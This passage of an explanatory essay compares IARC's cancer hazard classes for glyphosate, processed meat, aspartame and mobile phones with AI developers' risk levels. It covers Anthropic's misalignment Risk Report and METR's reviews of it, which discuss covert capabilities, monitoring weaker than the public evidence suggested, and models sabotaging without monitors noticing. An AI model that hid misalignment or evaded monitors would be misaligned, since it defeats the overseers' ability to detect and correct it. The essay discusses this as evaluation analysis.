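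The early leukaemia is the most worrying result, because these rats got it at far lower doses than those in the disputed mouse studies. But many of the other tumours were rare, so the findings depend on small numbers of animals. The study also has the problem of running many tests, since it compared dozens of kinds of tumour across nine exposed groups and two sexes. In earlier studies of other chemicals, American government pathologists had disagreed with some of the institute's diagnoses of leukaemia and lymphoma, partly because infected lungs can look similar to these cancers. An independent panel that re-read the slides without knowing the doses would help a great deal.

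The study makes little immediate difference to IARC's classification, because IARC already considered the animal evidence sufficient. It matters much more to the regulators who thought there was no convincing effect in animals. IARC's working groups in 2026 dealt with other agents, so glyphosate's classification still dates from 2015. The European Commission renewed glyphosate's approval until December 2033, after EFSA found no critical concerns in 2023. The EPA had planned to issue a new decision in 2026.

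### Conduct on both sides

In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, which concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to people. Other scientists and government agencies cited it for 25 years. In a 2015 internal email that came out in court in 2017, a Monsanto scientist suggested that the company could save money on a new paper by writing it in-house and having outside experts edit and sign it, and recalled that the company had handled the 2000 review that way.

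The journal retracted the review in late 2025. Its editor cited the apparent undisclosed role of Monsanto employees in writing it. He also objected that the review based its conclusions about cancer only on unpublished Monsanto studies, although other long-term studies were available.

Williams was also the lead author of *A review of the carcinogenic potential of glyphosate* (2016), which presents the findings of "four independent expert panels" that disagreed with IARC. Monsanto had paid a consultancy to convene the panels. In 2018 the journal published an expression of concern because the authors hadn't fully disclosed the company's involvement.

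IARC's critics have made accusations too. Portier attended the 2015 meeting as an invited specialist, not as a member of the working group. Soon afterward, he signed a contract with lawyers preparing to sue Monsanto, and he later campaigned publicly for IARC's conclusion. The contract came after the classification, so it can't have paid for it, but it is a good reason to check his later analyses carefully.

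Aaron Blair, who chaired the working group, was also an investigator on the Agricultural Health Study. He knew in 2015 that newer, unpublished data from the cohort showed no link with lymphoma. Reuters reported in 2017 that Blair had said under oath that these data would have lowered IARC's combined estimate. IARC replied that it considers only published evidence, which is consistent with how it treated Monsanto's studies. The data might not have changed the classification anyway, since the animal and mechanistic grades were enough for 2A. Still, it's uncomfortable that the chair knew of important evidence that his colleagues couldn't use.

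Reuters also compared a draft of the chapter on animal studies with the published version. According to the Genetic Literacy Project, a website that often criticises IARC, Reuters found ten changes, each deleting a negative conclusion about whether glyphosate causes tumours or replacing it with a neutral or positive one. Reuters couldn't find out who had made them. IARC replied that drafts are meant to be revised, and that most of the deleted passages came from a review co-written by a Monsanto scientist, which didn't include enough data for the group to check its claims. In the published volume, the group does say that it couldn't evaluate several studies for this reason. But without the drafts, outsiders can't check IARC's account of the group's deliberations.

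The best-documented misconduct is Monsanto's. It justifies distrust of reviews that the company influenced, but it doesn't show what glyphosate does to rats. The retraction removed a summary from the literature but didn't change the quality of the studies it summarized.

### METR and Anthropic

The glyphosate assessors reached opposite verdicts. In AI, an outside evaluator recently agreed with a developer's verdict but rejected much of the reasoning behind it, a kind of disagreement that can be harder to notice.

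Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the danger that its models might cause a catastrophe by acting on aims that nobody intended. It concludes that the overall risk is low. The report breaks its argument into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

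Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR, the evaluation organisation, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess in October was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They put less weight on the safeguards or on Anthropic's training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

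METR reached the same conclusion as Anthropic but for different reasons, and the difference matters when a new model arrives. If the risk is low because a model is well aligned, some of the reassurance may carry over to the next model if Anthropic trains it in the same way, whereas reassurance based on a model not being capable enough weakens as models improve. The two assessors could then reach opposite conclusions about the next model, even if neither has changed its mind.

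They also had different evidence. Anthropic could examine its own models, logs and staff. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, so they were judging Anthropic's account of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions during the process. The internal report contained examples that the public version left out, and these examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

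In a May review of the February report's section on automated research, METR (2026) had already agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

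Giving evaluators more access doesn't necessarily let the public see more. From August to October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers, so that METR could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Pesticide makers likewise keep safety studies confidential partly because a competitor could use them.

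The redactions matter because the result was close to a boundary. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic told the public its research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave about 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk from the mid-July models was low, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

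### What both sides need to publish

It took years of lawsuits, leaked drafts and requests for documents to find out why the glyphosate assessors disagreed. Much of that work would have been unnecessary if each had published four things in a form that people could compare:

| What to publish | IARC and ECHA on glyphosate | Anthropic and METR on misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Both: can it cause cancer? | Both: how high is the risk of catastrophe from the models covered? |
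| The object tested | IARC: glyphosate and the products containing it. ECHA: glyphosate | Anthropic: its models and safeguards. METR: Anthropic's written account of them |
| The evidence admitted | IARC: public studies. ECHA: confidential company studies as well | Anthropic: its own tests and records. METR: mainly the internal report |
| The decision rule | IARC: a table for combining grades. ECHA: legal criteria and an overall judgement | No shared standard for how much evidence makes a risk "low" |

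A safety question should specify who might be harmed and under what circumstances, since "Is glyphosate safe?" could be about eating bread with traces of it or about spraying it throughout a farming career. For an AI model, the question should also specify the exact version and the test conditions. Otherwise, two evaluators might publish different results for what they both call Astra because only one of them tested it with filters.

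A list of the evidence assessors left out is as important as a list of what they used. IARC's note on the 66 studies is a good model, because anyone who thinks the exclusion was a mistake knows which studies to look for. METR did something similar with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. When evidence has to stay secret, assessors can at least describe what kind it is, which conclusion it supports and whether the verdict would be the same without it.

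Decision rules are the hardest part for AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A full set of rules like IARC's may be years away, but an assessor can already state which findings would have changed the verdict. METR might write that it would stop calling the risk low if a model could carry out a certain kind of sabotage without the monitors noticing. Anthropic might write that it would still call the risk low in that case, provided its alignment tests found no problems. Readers would then know which experiment to ask for before the next model came out.

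## What follows automatically from a class

IARC leaves policy to governments, but a government can write IARC's findings into its own law, so that a classification creates legal duties there. An automatic trigger is a rule that attaches a fixed consequence to a class without anyone weighing the individual case. Glyphosate faced automatic triggers in California and the European Union, as well as lawsuits in American courts, where juries decide case by case.

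### California's list

California voters approved Proposition 65 in 1986. It requires the state to publish a list of chemicals "known to the state to cause cancer" and businesses to warn people before exposing them to anything on the list. A chemical can be added to the list in four ways, one of which depends on IARC. Proposition 65 refers to a section of the state's Labor Code, which refers to substances that IARC lists as human or animal carcinogens. If a chemical fits that description, the Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) must list it, even if its own scientists disagree.

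OEHHA's scientists had reviewed glyphosate in 1997 and 2007 and found it unlikely to cause cancer, but those reviews made no difference after IARC's finding. OEHHA received 9,183 comments, according to its *Glyphosate to be Listed under Proposition 65*, but had announced that it could not consider arguments about the quality of IARC's evidence. It added glyphosate to the list in July 2017.

The trigger for listing depends on the evidence grades as well as the group. The Synergist's *California to List Glyphosate, Three Insecticides under Proposition 65* reported OEHHA's September 2015 notice that it would list glyphosate and three insecticides that IARC had evaluated at the same meeting. Two of the insecticides, parathion and tetrachlorvinphos, were only in Group 2B, while diazinon, in the higher Group 2A, was not in the notice. California looks for *sufficient* evidence of cancer, and IARC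 had found only limited evidence for diazinon in both humans and animals. If IARC had also graded the animal evidence on glyphosate as limited, glyphosate would have stayed in 2A, but the listing probably wouldn't have been triggered.

Monsanto objected that a foreign body, unaccountable to Californians, was deciding what California "knows". In *Monsanto Company v. Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment* (2018), the California Court of Appeal answered that voters had made the policy decision in 1986, partly because they thought state agencies had failed to protect them, and had left IARC only a question of fact. The court also noted a safeguard in the law that exempts a business from having to warn anyone if it can show that the exposure poses "no significant risk". State regulations define this as no more than one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people exposed for a lifetime.

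Unlike the listing, the exemption depends on exposure and potency. Varnol, the invented wood preservative, causes tumours in half of rats at 40 mg/kg a day. If people are as sensitive as rats and risk is proportional to dose, one case in 100,000 corresponds to 0.0008 mg/kg a day, or 56 micrograms a day for a 70-kilogram person. For the preservative that is a thousand times more potent, the limit would be 0.056 micrograms a day. Both would be listed in the same words, but a business could expose people to a thousand times as much varnol before it had to warn them.

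The exemption protects businesses less than this suggests, because they have to prove that it applies. Each violation can cost up to $2,500 a day, and both the state and private citizens can sue. California's attorney general can tell someone planning to sue that the case has no merit, but that person can still sue. A business may therefore spend less on printing a warning than on proving that it is exempt.

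### From "probably" to "known"

Farming groups and Monsanto also sued in federal court over the warning's wording. The US Constitution limits the government's power to dictate what businesses tell their customers, but courts are more lenient if the required statement is "purely factual and uncontroversial". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled two to one in *Nawg v. Rob Bonta* (2023) that the glyphosate warning didn't qualify.

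The standard warning tells customers that a chemical is "known to the State of California to cause cancer". This is legally correct, because "known" covers any chemical that Proposition 65 requires the state to list as a carcinogen. The judges thought an ordinary shopper would take it to mean something quite different. IARC had called the chemical "probably" carcinogenic and most regulators had called it "unlikely" to be, but the trigger still led to a warning with the word "known".

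California proposed several other wordings. One gave IARC's grades for the animal and human evidence and added that the EPA considered glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer. The majority rejected every version, including the newest, because the overall message was still the disputed claim that glyphosate is unsafe. Judge Mary Schroeder dissented and would have sent the newest wording back to the trial judge. She objected that the majority had looked at the overall message instead of checking whether the contents were accurate. Her objection is strong, because under the majority's approach it is hard to see how a state could ever require a warning about a disputed hazard, however carefully it described the dispute.

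Businesses must start warning people twelve months after a listing. The trial judge first blocked the glyphosate warning in February 2018, about four months before that period ended. California took more than two years to act on IARC's finding, and the supposedly automatic trigger never led to a glyphosate warning that the state could enforce.

### The European cut-off

A listing in California doesn't ban or restrict a chemical, as OEHHA's *Glyphosate and Proposition 65* explains. Under the European Union's 2009 pesticide regulation, by contrast, the EU has to approve a pesticide's active substance, the ingredient that kills the weed or pest, before farmers can use the pesticide. It generally can't approve a substance that belongs in carcinogen Category 1A or 1B under the European version of the GHS.

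The EU can make two narrow exceptions. It can approve the substance if human exposure is negligible, meaning that people use it in closed systems or otherwise avoid contact with it, and that residues in food stay below a very low default limit. It can also approve the substance for up to five years if farmers have no other way to control a serious danger to their crops. This second exception does not cover Category 1A carcinogens or Category 1B carcinogens that have no safe threshold.

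A Category 2 carcinogen doesn't face this ban and goes through an ordinary risk assessment, so the choice between 1B and 2 can decide whether a substance is approved. Because ECHA gave glyphosate no cancer category, the EU was free to assess the risk and renew its approval. IARC's grade for the animal evidence would normally have put glyphosate in 1B. The exception for negligible exposure would hardly have helped then, because farmers spray glyphosate in open fields. They could have lost one of their main weedkillers over a disagreement about a few mouse tumours, however small the residues in bread.

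### Juries and the Supreme Court

An IARC classification has no automatic effect in tort law, under which people sue for harm. Lawyers can show the classification to a jury, but the jury has to decide whether the product caused one particular person's illness. The usual standard in a civil case is "more likely than not", and a Group 2A classification doesn't imply that this standard is met.

Even a convincing link between glyphosate and lymphoma might not meet this standard. The highest relative risk in the main studies was 1.41. If glyphosate caused the whole increase, 100 out of every 141 exposed people with lymphoma would have had it anyway. The chance that glyphosate caused any one case would be 41 ÷ 141, or 29%. Based on averages alone, that chance exceeds 50% only if the relative risk is above 2. Someone exposed to much more glyphosate than the people in the studies could still have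 a better case.

About a dozen juries nevertheless found that Roundup had caused the plaintiffs' cancer. According to law professor Michael Herz's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Monsanto had settled more than 100,000 claims for about $11 billion, and some 69,000 lawsuits were still pending in July. A judge had given preliminary approval to a further settlement of $7.25 billion.

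One of the successful plaintiffs was John Durnell, a Missouri man who had used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma. A jury awarded him $1.25 million because Monsanto had not put a cancer warning on the label. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him, seven to two, in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* on 25 June 2026.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority. Federal pesticide law forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Before the EPA registers a pesticide, it must decide that the label contains every necessary warning, and the manufacturer must then use that label until the EPA approves or requires a change. The EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning. A state jury that punishes Monsanto for omitting that warning in effect requires a different label, so federal law pre-empts (overrides)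 the claim. The Court reasoned the same way about medical devices in 2008.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought the majority had picked the wrong federal requirement. The same law also forbids companies to sell a pesticide whose label lacks a necessary warning, and registration is no defence if they do. The EPA's approval is therefore only evidence that a label is adequate. On this reading, Missouri required the same thing that federal law already required. Jackson gave the example of a Roundup label that the EPA approved in 1999. The agency then found that the product could leak onto people who followed the directions, and fined Monsanto for selling it without a warning.

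The two sides also disagreed about what should happen when new evidence appears. Kavanaugh relied on the EPA, which can demand more data, must review each pesticide every 15 years and has to answer petitions from the public. Jackson thought lawsuits gave manufacturers a useful incentive to keep up with the evidence.

The Court decided who can require a cancer warning on the label, not whether glyphosate causes cancer. In practice this gives the EPA's judgement its own automatic consequence, because as long as the EPA approves a label without the warning, the manufacturer has a defence against claims like Durnell's. The Court added that a state could still ban a pesticide outright, so Missouri may forbid Roundup but may not require a cancer warning on the bottle.

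Herz thinks the ruling probably also ends Proposition 65 warnings for registered pesticides, but expects little effect beyond pesticide labels. Joshua Hjelmaas of Iowa State University expects a wider effect, because federal laws on food and consumer products contain nearly identical clauses, which companies will probably use in the same way (*SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). The remaining Roundup plaintiffs can try other legal theories, but warning claims made up the vast majority of the litigation, according to High Plains Journal's *High court sides with Monsanto on Roundup cancer warning label*.

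### The argument over automatic triggers

The best case for automatic triggers is that they leave less to negotiate. Once IARC had published its finding, lobbyists could not persuade OEHHA to reinterpret the mouse studies, and the voters of 1986 wanted it that way. Triggers also make the consequences predictable. A pesticide company knows years in advance what Category 1B would mean and can start looking for a substitute. And a state that relies on IARC doesn't have to pay its own scientists to repeat the review.

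Automatic consequences can also be faster than case-by-case decisions, though glyphosate is a poor example of this. Case-by-case decisions can be slow too, as the long wait for a new EPA decision on glyphosate shows.

But a company that can't influence what follows from a class will try to influence the class. If Category 1B automatically leads to a ban, a pathologist's opinion of one mouse kidney can be worth a great deal of money. The fights over glyphosate and titanium dioxide were mostly about classification, and the side that wanted a lower class could present its commercial argument as a scientific one. Classifiers also know what will follow, so a scientist who thinks a ban would be excessive may start to find the animal evidence less convincing, perhaps without noticing.

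A trigger also treats every member of a class alike. The European cut-off applies to a weak carcinogen backed by good evidence but not to a potent one backed by slightly worse evidence. California does better because its exemption accounts for the dose.

Another difficulty is that one class may have to serve several purposes. Suppose missing a real carcinogen does society 9 units of harm, a needless warning does 1 and a needless ban does 9. By the rule for weighing false alarms against misses, a warning is worthwhile when the probability of a real hazard is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%, and a ban only when it is above 9 ÷ (9 + 9), or 50%. At 30%, the government should print the warning and allow the product. No single boundary between classes can be right for both decisions, so triggers are easiest to defend when the consequence imposes little burden and is easy to reverse.

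### What High and Critical set off

OpenAI's levels trigger requirements inside the company. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development. OpenAI announced stricter rules for Astra within a day of finding that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, whereas California took more than two years to add one weedkiller to a list.

OpenAI could move so quickly because it wrote the rule, assigned the level and controlled the model. This arrangement is also a weakness, because a developer that gives its own model a higher level has to pay for the safeguards and the delay. IARC comes under pressure from companies that would lose money from a classification, but it doesn't lose any itself. OpenAI did accept an expensive classification for Astra, which is a good sign, but nobody outside the company could have forced it to.

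OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax the requirements that follow from a class if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce that it was adjusting its requirements, and judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Anthropic loosened the connection in a different way. Under its earlier policies, a model that crossed a capability threshold needed the matching safeguards, and Anthropic was supposed to pause if it couldn't provide them. Its February 2026 policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from the safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt as capabilities grow. Some of these industry-wide safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights from the most capable government hackers, may be beyond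 any single company. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while others carried on.

The most demanding safeguards used to be required once a threshold was crossed, but now they are only recommended. Chris Painter, who works on policy at METR, found the change understandable but warned that danger could build up gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm.

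Weakening the consequence of crossing a threshold makes it easier to classify a model honestly. If doing so would force a company to stop while its rivals continued, its staff would have a strong reason to find that the model hadn't quite crossed the threshold. But the change also means that customers, governments and competitors can no longer tell in advance what Anthropic will do when a model crosses it.

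Anthropic's list for the industry is roughly like IARC's groups would be without laws such as Proposition 65. It can inform a government, but no one is obliged to act on it until a government adopts it.

### Developers' levels in law

California and the European Union have both given developers' levels some legal force. Neither has handed the classification to an outside body.

| Rule | Who assigns the class or level | Who decides what follows |
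|---|---|---|
| Proposition 65 | IARC | California's voters |
| EU pesticide regulation | EU authorities | EU lawmakers |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer, but the state can enforce it |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | The developer, within limits set by the code |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework explaining what thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks and how they apply safeguards. They must follow the framework, and if they change it significantly, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Unlike Proposition 65, SB 53 doesn't give private citizens the power to enforce its requirements.

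A developer's legal duties depend heavily on how it worded its own framework, because the state doesn't choose the thresholds or the safeguards. The attorney general can enforce a company's commitment not to release a High model without certain safeguards, but has much less to enforce if the company wrote only that it will consider safeguards where appropriate. This gives companies a reason to promise less, although publishing the frameworks lets people see which companies have done so.

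The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They must also explain how they will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.

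This comes closer to a trigger, since an unacceptable risk has a required consequence. But the developer still defines which risks are unacceptable and decides whether its model poses one, much as if a pesticide company wrote its own definition of Category 1B.

A level could also become evidence in an American lawsuit. A developer that has publicly rated a model Critical for cyberattacks could hardly claim that it didn't foresee one. It also couldn't rely on Monsanto's defence, because no federal agency approves a model's level or requires the developer to use an approved warning. Both points give a company a reason to choose the lower level when the evidence is unclear. SB 53 discourages this by forbidding developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the attorney general would have to show that a borderline judgement was misleading and not just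 mistaken.

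## How the public reads hazard classes and capability levels

Laws and company policies set out the consequences of assigning a class, but most people read about a class in a news story and have to work out for themselves what it means. When IARC put processed meat in Group 1 in October 2015, people wondered why bacon was in the same group as cigarettes.

### Bacon and cigarettes

*Processed meat causes cancer; red meat suspected* (2015), a Reuters story in Manitoba Co-operator, reports that eating 50 grams of processed meat a day, about one hot dog, raises the risk of bowel cancer by 18%. This figure means little without a baseline. Suppose 50 in every 1,000 people get bowel cancer in their lifetime, which is roughly the rate in rich countries. If they all ate an extra hot dog every day, the number would rise to 59. One extra hot dog a week would add about one case per 1,000, assuming risk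 rises in proportion to the amount eaten.

Smokers are about 20 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, according to *WHO report says eating processed meat is carcinogenic* from Harvard's Nutrition Source. If 10 in 1,000 non-smokers get it, about 200 in 1,000 smokers will. Country Guide's *Processed meat can cause cancer, red meat probably can* gives the estimates of yearly deaths that IARC quoted in 2015.

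| | Lifetime cases per 1,000 without it | With it | Extra cases | Cancer deaths a year worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 g of processed meat a day (bowel cancer) | 50 (assumed) | 59 | 9 | 34,000 |
| Smoking (lung cancer) | 10 (assumed) | About 200 | About 190 | About 1 million (all cancers) |

The death counts also depend on how many people smoke or eat processed meat, so they don't show how dangerous either habit is for one person. But smoking is more than 20 times worse on both measures.

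The Reuters headline was accurate about processed meat, and the story included the 18% and the 34,000 deaths. Red meat was reported less accurately. IARC had put it in Group 2A on limited evidence in humans and strong mechanistic evidence, according to its announcement, *IARC Monographs evaluate consumption of red meat and processed meat* (UICC, 2015). The headline of Fred Hutch's *WHO classifies red meat 'probably carcinogenic'* (2015) kept the "probably", but the article opened by saying the report asserted that eating red meat "causes a higher risk of colorectal cancer". Fred Hutch is a cancer research centre, so even specialists can leave out the uncertainty when they describe a classification.

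Australia's agriculture minister called IARC's report "a farce", and the North American Meat Institute accused the agency of torturing the data, Medical Xpress (2015) reported. Three days after the announcement, the WHO stressed that it wasn't asking people to stop eating meat. An expert commenting in ecancer's *IARC classifies processed meats as carcinogenic* gave more helpful advice, suggesting that people who ate a lot of processed meat think about cutting down and telling everyone else that an occasional bacon roll would do little harm.

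*Processed Meats, Cancer, and Risk Communication* (Sandman, 2016), a draft article, calls the episode a "Non-Warning Warning" in its subtitle. The name fits, because IARC told people that ham causes cancer and the WHO told them they could go on eating it. Both statements can be true, but a reader can't learn from either one how much ham is too much.

Nearly eleven years later, the WHO still gives no number. Its *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026) says that the data didn't allow a conclusion about whether a safe level exists, and that a guideline is on the way. It states clearly that the groups don't measure the likelihood of cancer, but it also calls Group 2A "the second highest hazard classification", which sounds like a scale of danger. It omits the estimate of 34,000 deaths that IARC's *Q&A on the carcinogenicity of the consumption of red meat* (2015) included.

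In April 2016 Reuters published a long criticism of IARC's communication, which newspapers ran under their own headings. Kelland's *How the WHO’s cancer agency confuses consumers* has a subheading that says bacon "ranks alongside plutonium as a carcinogen". The text, which also ran in The Japan Times as *How the World Health Organization's cancer agency confuses consumers* (2016), contrasts the one agent IARC had found "probably not" carcinogenic with 988 others that "pose some level of risk or need further research". IARC hadn't assessed the level of risk for any of them, so the article repeated some of the confusion it criticised. The Ecologist's *Industry fingerprints all over Reuters' attack on IARC over glyphosate and cancer* objects that most of the critics Kelland quoted had ties to industry. That may explain the article's slant, but there was also plenty to criticise in IARC's own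 wording.

### Aspartame's two verdicts

IARC and JECFA's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (14 July 2023) gave the public a hazard assessment and a risk assessment of the sweetener aspartame together. IARC assessed the hazard and put aspartame in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic". JECFA, an expert committee on food additives run by the WHO and the UN's food agency, assessed the risk and kept its daily limit of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

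The release expressed the limit in cans of diet drink. At 40 milligrams of aspartame per kilogram of body weight, a 70-kilogram adult can have 2,800 milligrams a day. A can contains 200 or 300 milligrams, so an adult of that weight who got no aspartame from other food would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans a day to exceed the limit. This is much more useful than the advice on ham, because readers can compare it with what they drink.

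Many people had already heard the hazard finding alone, however, because Reuters had reported the leaked classification on 29 June. The next day, the International Council of Beverages Associations' *Leaked aspartame opinion misleading, more comprehensive review underway* (2023) pointed out that aloe vera and pickled vegetables had the same classification and concluded that aspartame was no more of a hazard than aloe vera. The shared classification shows only that the evidence about both is similarly weak, not how their hazards compare.

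The two bodies' conclusions in the joint release were quite close. The release describes the human evidence that can put an agent in 2B as "limited, but not convincing", and JECFA also found the evidence of a link with cancer in humans "not convincing". Some of the trade press still presented the release as a quarrel, and FoodNavigator-USA's *A house divided* (2023) reported that the two bodies had reached different conclusions.

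The soft drink industry chose the verdict on aspartame that it preferred. In Nosh's *Misleading, Inaccurate, and Fear-mongering*, the head of the American Beverage Association says that JECFA's conclusions are what matter for consumers. WNYC's *What you need to know about aspartame and cancer* (2023) combines the two verdicts by quoting a WHO director, who says the concern is for "high consumers".

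Consumers hardly reacted. Food Dive reported on a survey of 150,000 people by the research company HundredX, which compared how many customers planned to drink more or less of particular brands. After the announcement, this measure was up 2% since May for leading diet sodas and 1% for regular ones. In an American survey conducted in April 2024 by IFIC (2025), an organisation partly funded by food companies, 16% of people said they had started using low-calorie sweeteners or increased their use in the previous twelve months, while 17% said they had stopped or cut down.

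These surveys measured behaviour, so they can't show whether people understood the joint statement, ignored it or never heard of it. Mobile phone users had reacted similarly in 2011, when IARC put the radio waves from phones in Group 2B without a matching statement of risk. About 80% knew of the finding, but fewer than 20% planned to act on it, according to a poll in eWeek's *Mobile Users Brush Off Reports of Cell Phone, Cancer Link* (2011).

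A Swedish survey gives some idea of what people believed. In April 2024, Brynskog, Hultstrand and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the uncertainties*, asked 1,520 adults whether various things increase the risk of cancer:

| Factor | Closest IARC classification | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Burnt food | Acrylamide, which forms in it: 2A | 50.4% |
| Artificial sweeteners | Aspartame: 2B | 45.3% |
| Lack of sleep | Night shift work: 2A | 30.3% |
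| Mobile phones | Radio waves: 2B | 17.4% |
| Coffee | Coffee: 3 | 5.5% |

Sweeteners and phones are both linked to Group 2B, but people were more than twice as likely to suspect sweeteners, despite the reassuring joint statement about them. The statement may still have helped, since there is no earlier Swedish figure for comparison. People who thought "possibly" also had to choose between "yes", "no" and "don't know". Still, the survey shows that people's beliefs don't follow IARC's groups very closely. Even experts can get the groups wrong. Brynskog and colleagues list five, including Group 4, which IARC dropped in 2019.

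### Experiments on IARC's wording

Researchers now commonly use the 2011 press release on mobile phones in experiments. It cited one study that found a 40% higher risk of glioma, a kind of brain cancer, among the heaviest users. Wiedemann, Boerner and Repacholi (2014), in *Do people understand IARC's 2B categorization of RF fields from cell phones?*, showed part of the release to 2,013 students at the University of Innsbruck and asked how many additional people would get cancer.

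Most people chose 4 in 10. About 4.7 in 100,000 adults get glioma each year, so a 40% increase would add 1.9 cases per 100,000 each year. Over 50 years of heavy use, that would add up to about 1 extra case per 1,000 people, and 4 in 10 is 400 times as high.

Only about 10% of the students chose "a number greater than 0", the answer that the researchers counted as correct. The release gave no baseline, so it could support only that answer, but some students may have rejected the answer as a trick. The students were also volunteers from the 27,000 whom the researchers invited, so the 10% isn't a reliable measure of how many people understand IARC. The preference for 4 in 10 is stronger evidence of misunderstanding. Even *Comments on "Do people understand IARC’s 2B categorization of RF fields* (2014), a blog post that dismisses the paper as a polemic, accepts that most laypeople don't understand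 "possibly carcinogenic" or "40% risk increase".

Readers may also assign their own numbers to "probably" and "possibly". *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* (Wiedemann, Boerner and Freudenstein, 2021) cites an earlier German study in which laypeople gave "rarely", "occasionally" and "frequently" different numbers from those in the health agency's official definitions.

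*Framing effects in risk communication messages* (Freudenstein, Croft and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it helps to explain that IARC identifies hazards. The study randomly gave people IARC's original press release on phones, or the release with extra text presenting it as either a risk assessment or a hazard identification. The hazard version reduced the number of people who mistook the release for a risk assessment, but it didn't change how risky people thought phones were.

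Across all three groups, people who believed that IARC had identified a hazard rather than measured a risk thought the risk was lower. Understanding the difference may calm people, but those who already thought phones were safe may also have been readier to believe that IARC hadn't measured a risk. The second explanation is worth taking seriously because the extra text improved understanding without reducing worry.

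The difference between hazard and risk isn't obvious to laypeople, and *The hazards of hazard identification in environmental epidemiology*, a commentary, finds that it isn't obvious to scientists from different disciplines either. The European Union's 2019 law on food safety assessment mentions the public's "ambiguity" about this difference. Maxim, Mazzocchi and colleagues (2021) reviewed the research in *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* to help the European Commission respond.

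GHS labels face a similar obstacle. *Persistent, Mobile, Toxic*, a study of chemical warning labels, describes "intuitive toxicology", which includes the assumption that a toxic chemical is harmful at any dose. A cancer warning that stays the same at every dose will be little help to someone who thinks this way. A shopper could also easily think that "Warning" on a suspected carcinogen means the chemical is a weaker carcinogen, when it means the evidence is weaker.

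### Three ways to misread a class

The cases of meat, aspartame and phones involve two separate mistakes. One is confusing the certainty of the evidence with the severity of the harm, as when someone concludes from Group 1 that bacon is as dangerous as plutonium. Another is confusing hazard with risk, as when someone concludes from Group 2B that a daily can of diet cola may well give them cancer. A third mistake is assuming that "not classifiable" means safe. The experiments on phones didn't test for this mistake, because phones are in Group 2B.

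AI capability levels invite all three, but the first one tends to run backwards:

| Misreading | IARC groups | AI levels |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing certainty with severity | "Group 1, so it must be extremely dangerous" | "Critical, so the testers must be certain" |
| Taking a hazard for a risk | "Possibly carcinogenic, so I may get cancer from it" | "Critical, so the version on sale will probably cause a disaster" |
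| Taking the lack of a finding for safety | "Not classifiable, so it's harmless" | "Below High, so it's harmless" |

IARC's groups rank the strength of the evidence that an agent causes cancer, but readers take them as rankings of how dangerous the agent is. With AI capability levels, which rank danger, readers may make the opposite mistake. They may take a level as evidence that a model is dangerous, especially when the developer assigned that level as a precaution.

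Security engineers commonly grade software flaws as low, medium, high or critical, and critical flaws need fixing at once. A reader who knows that scale could take a "critical cybersecurity risk" in an AI model to mean that the model itself has a serious security flaw.

### Headlines about Astra

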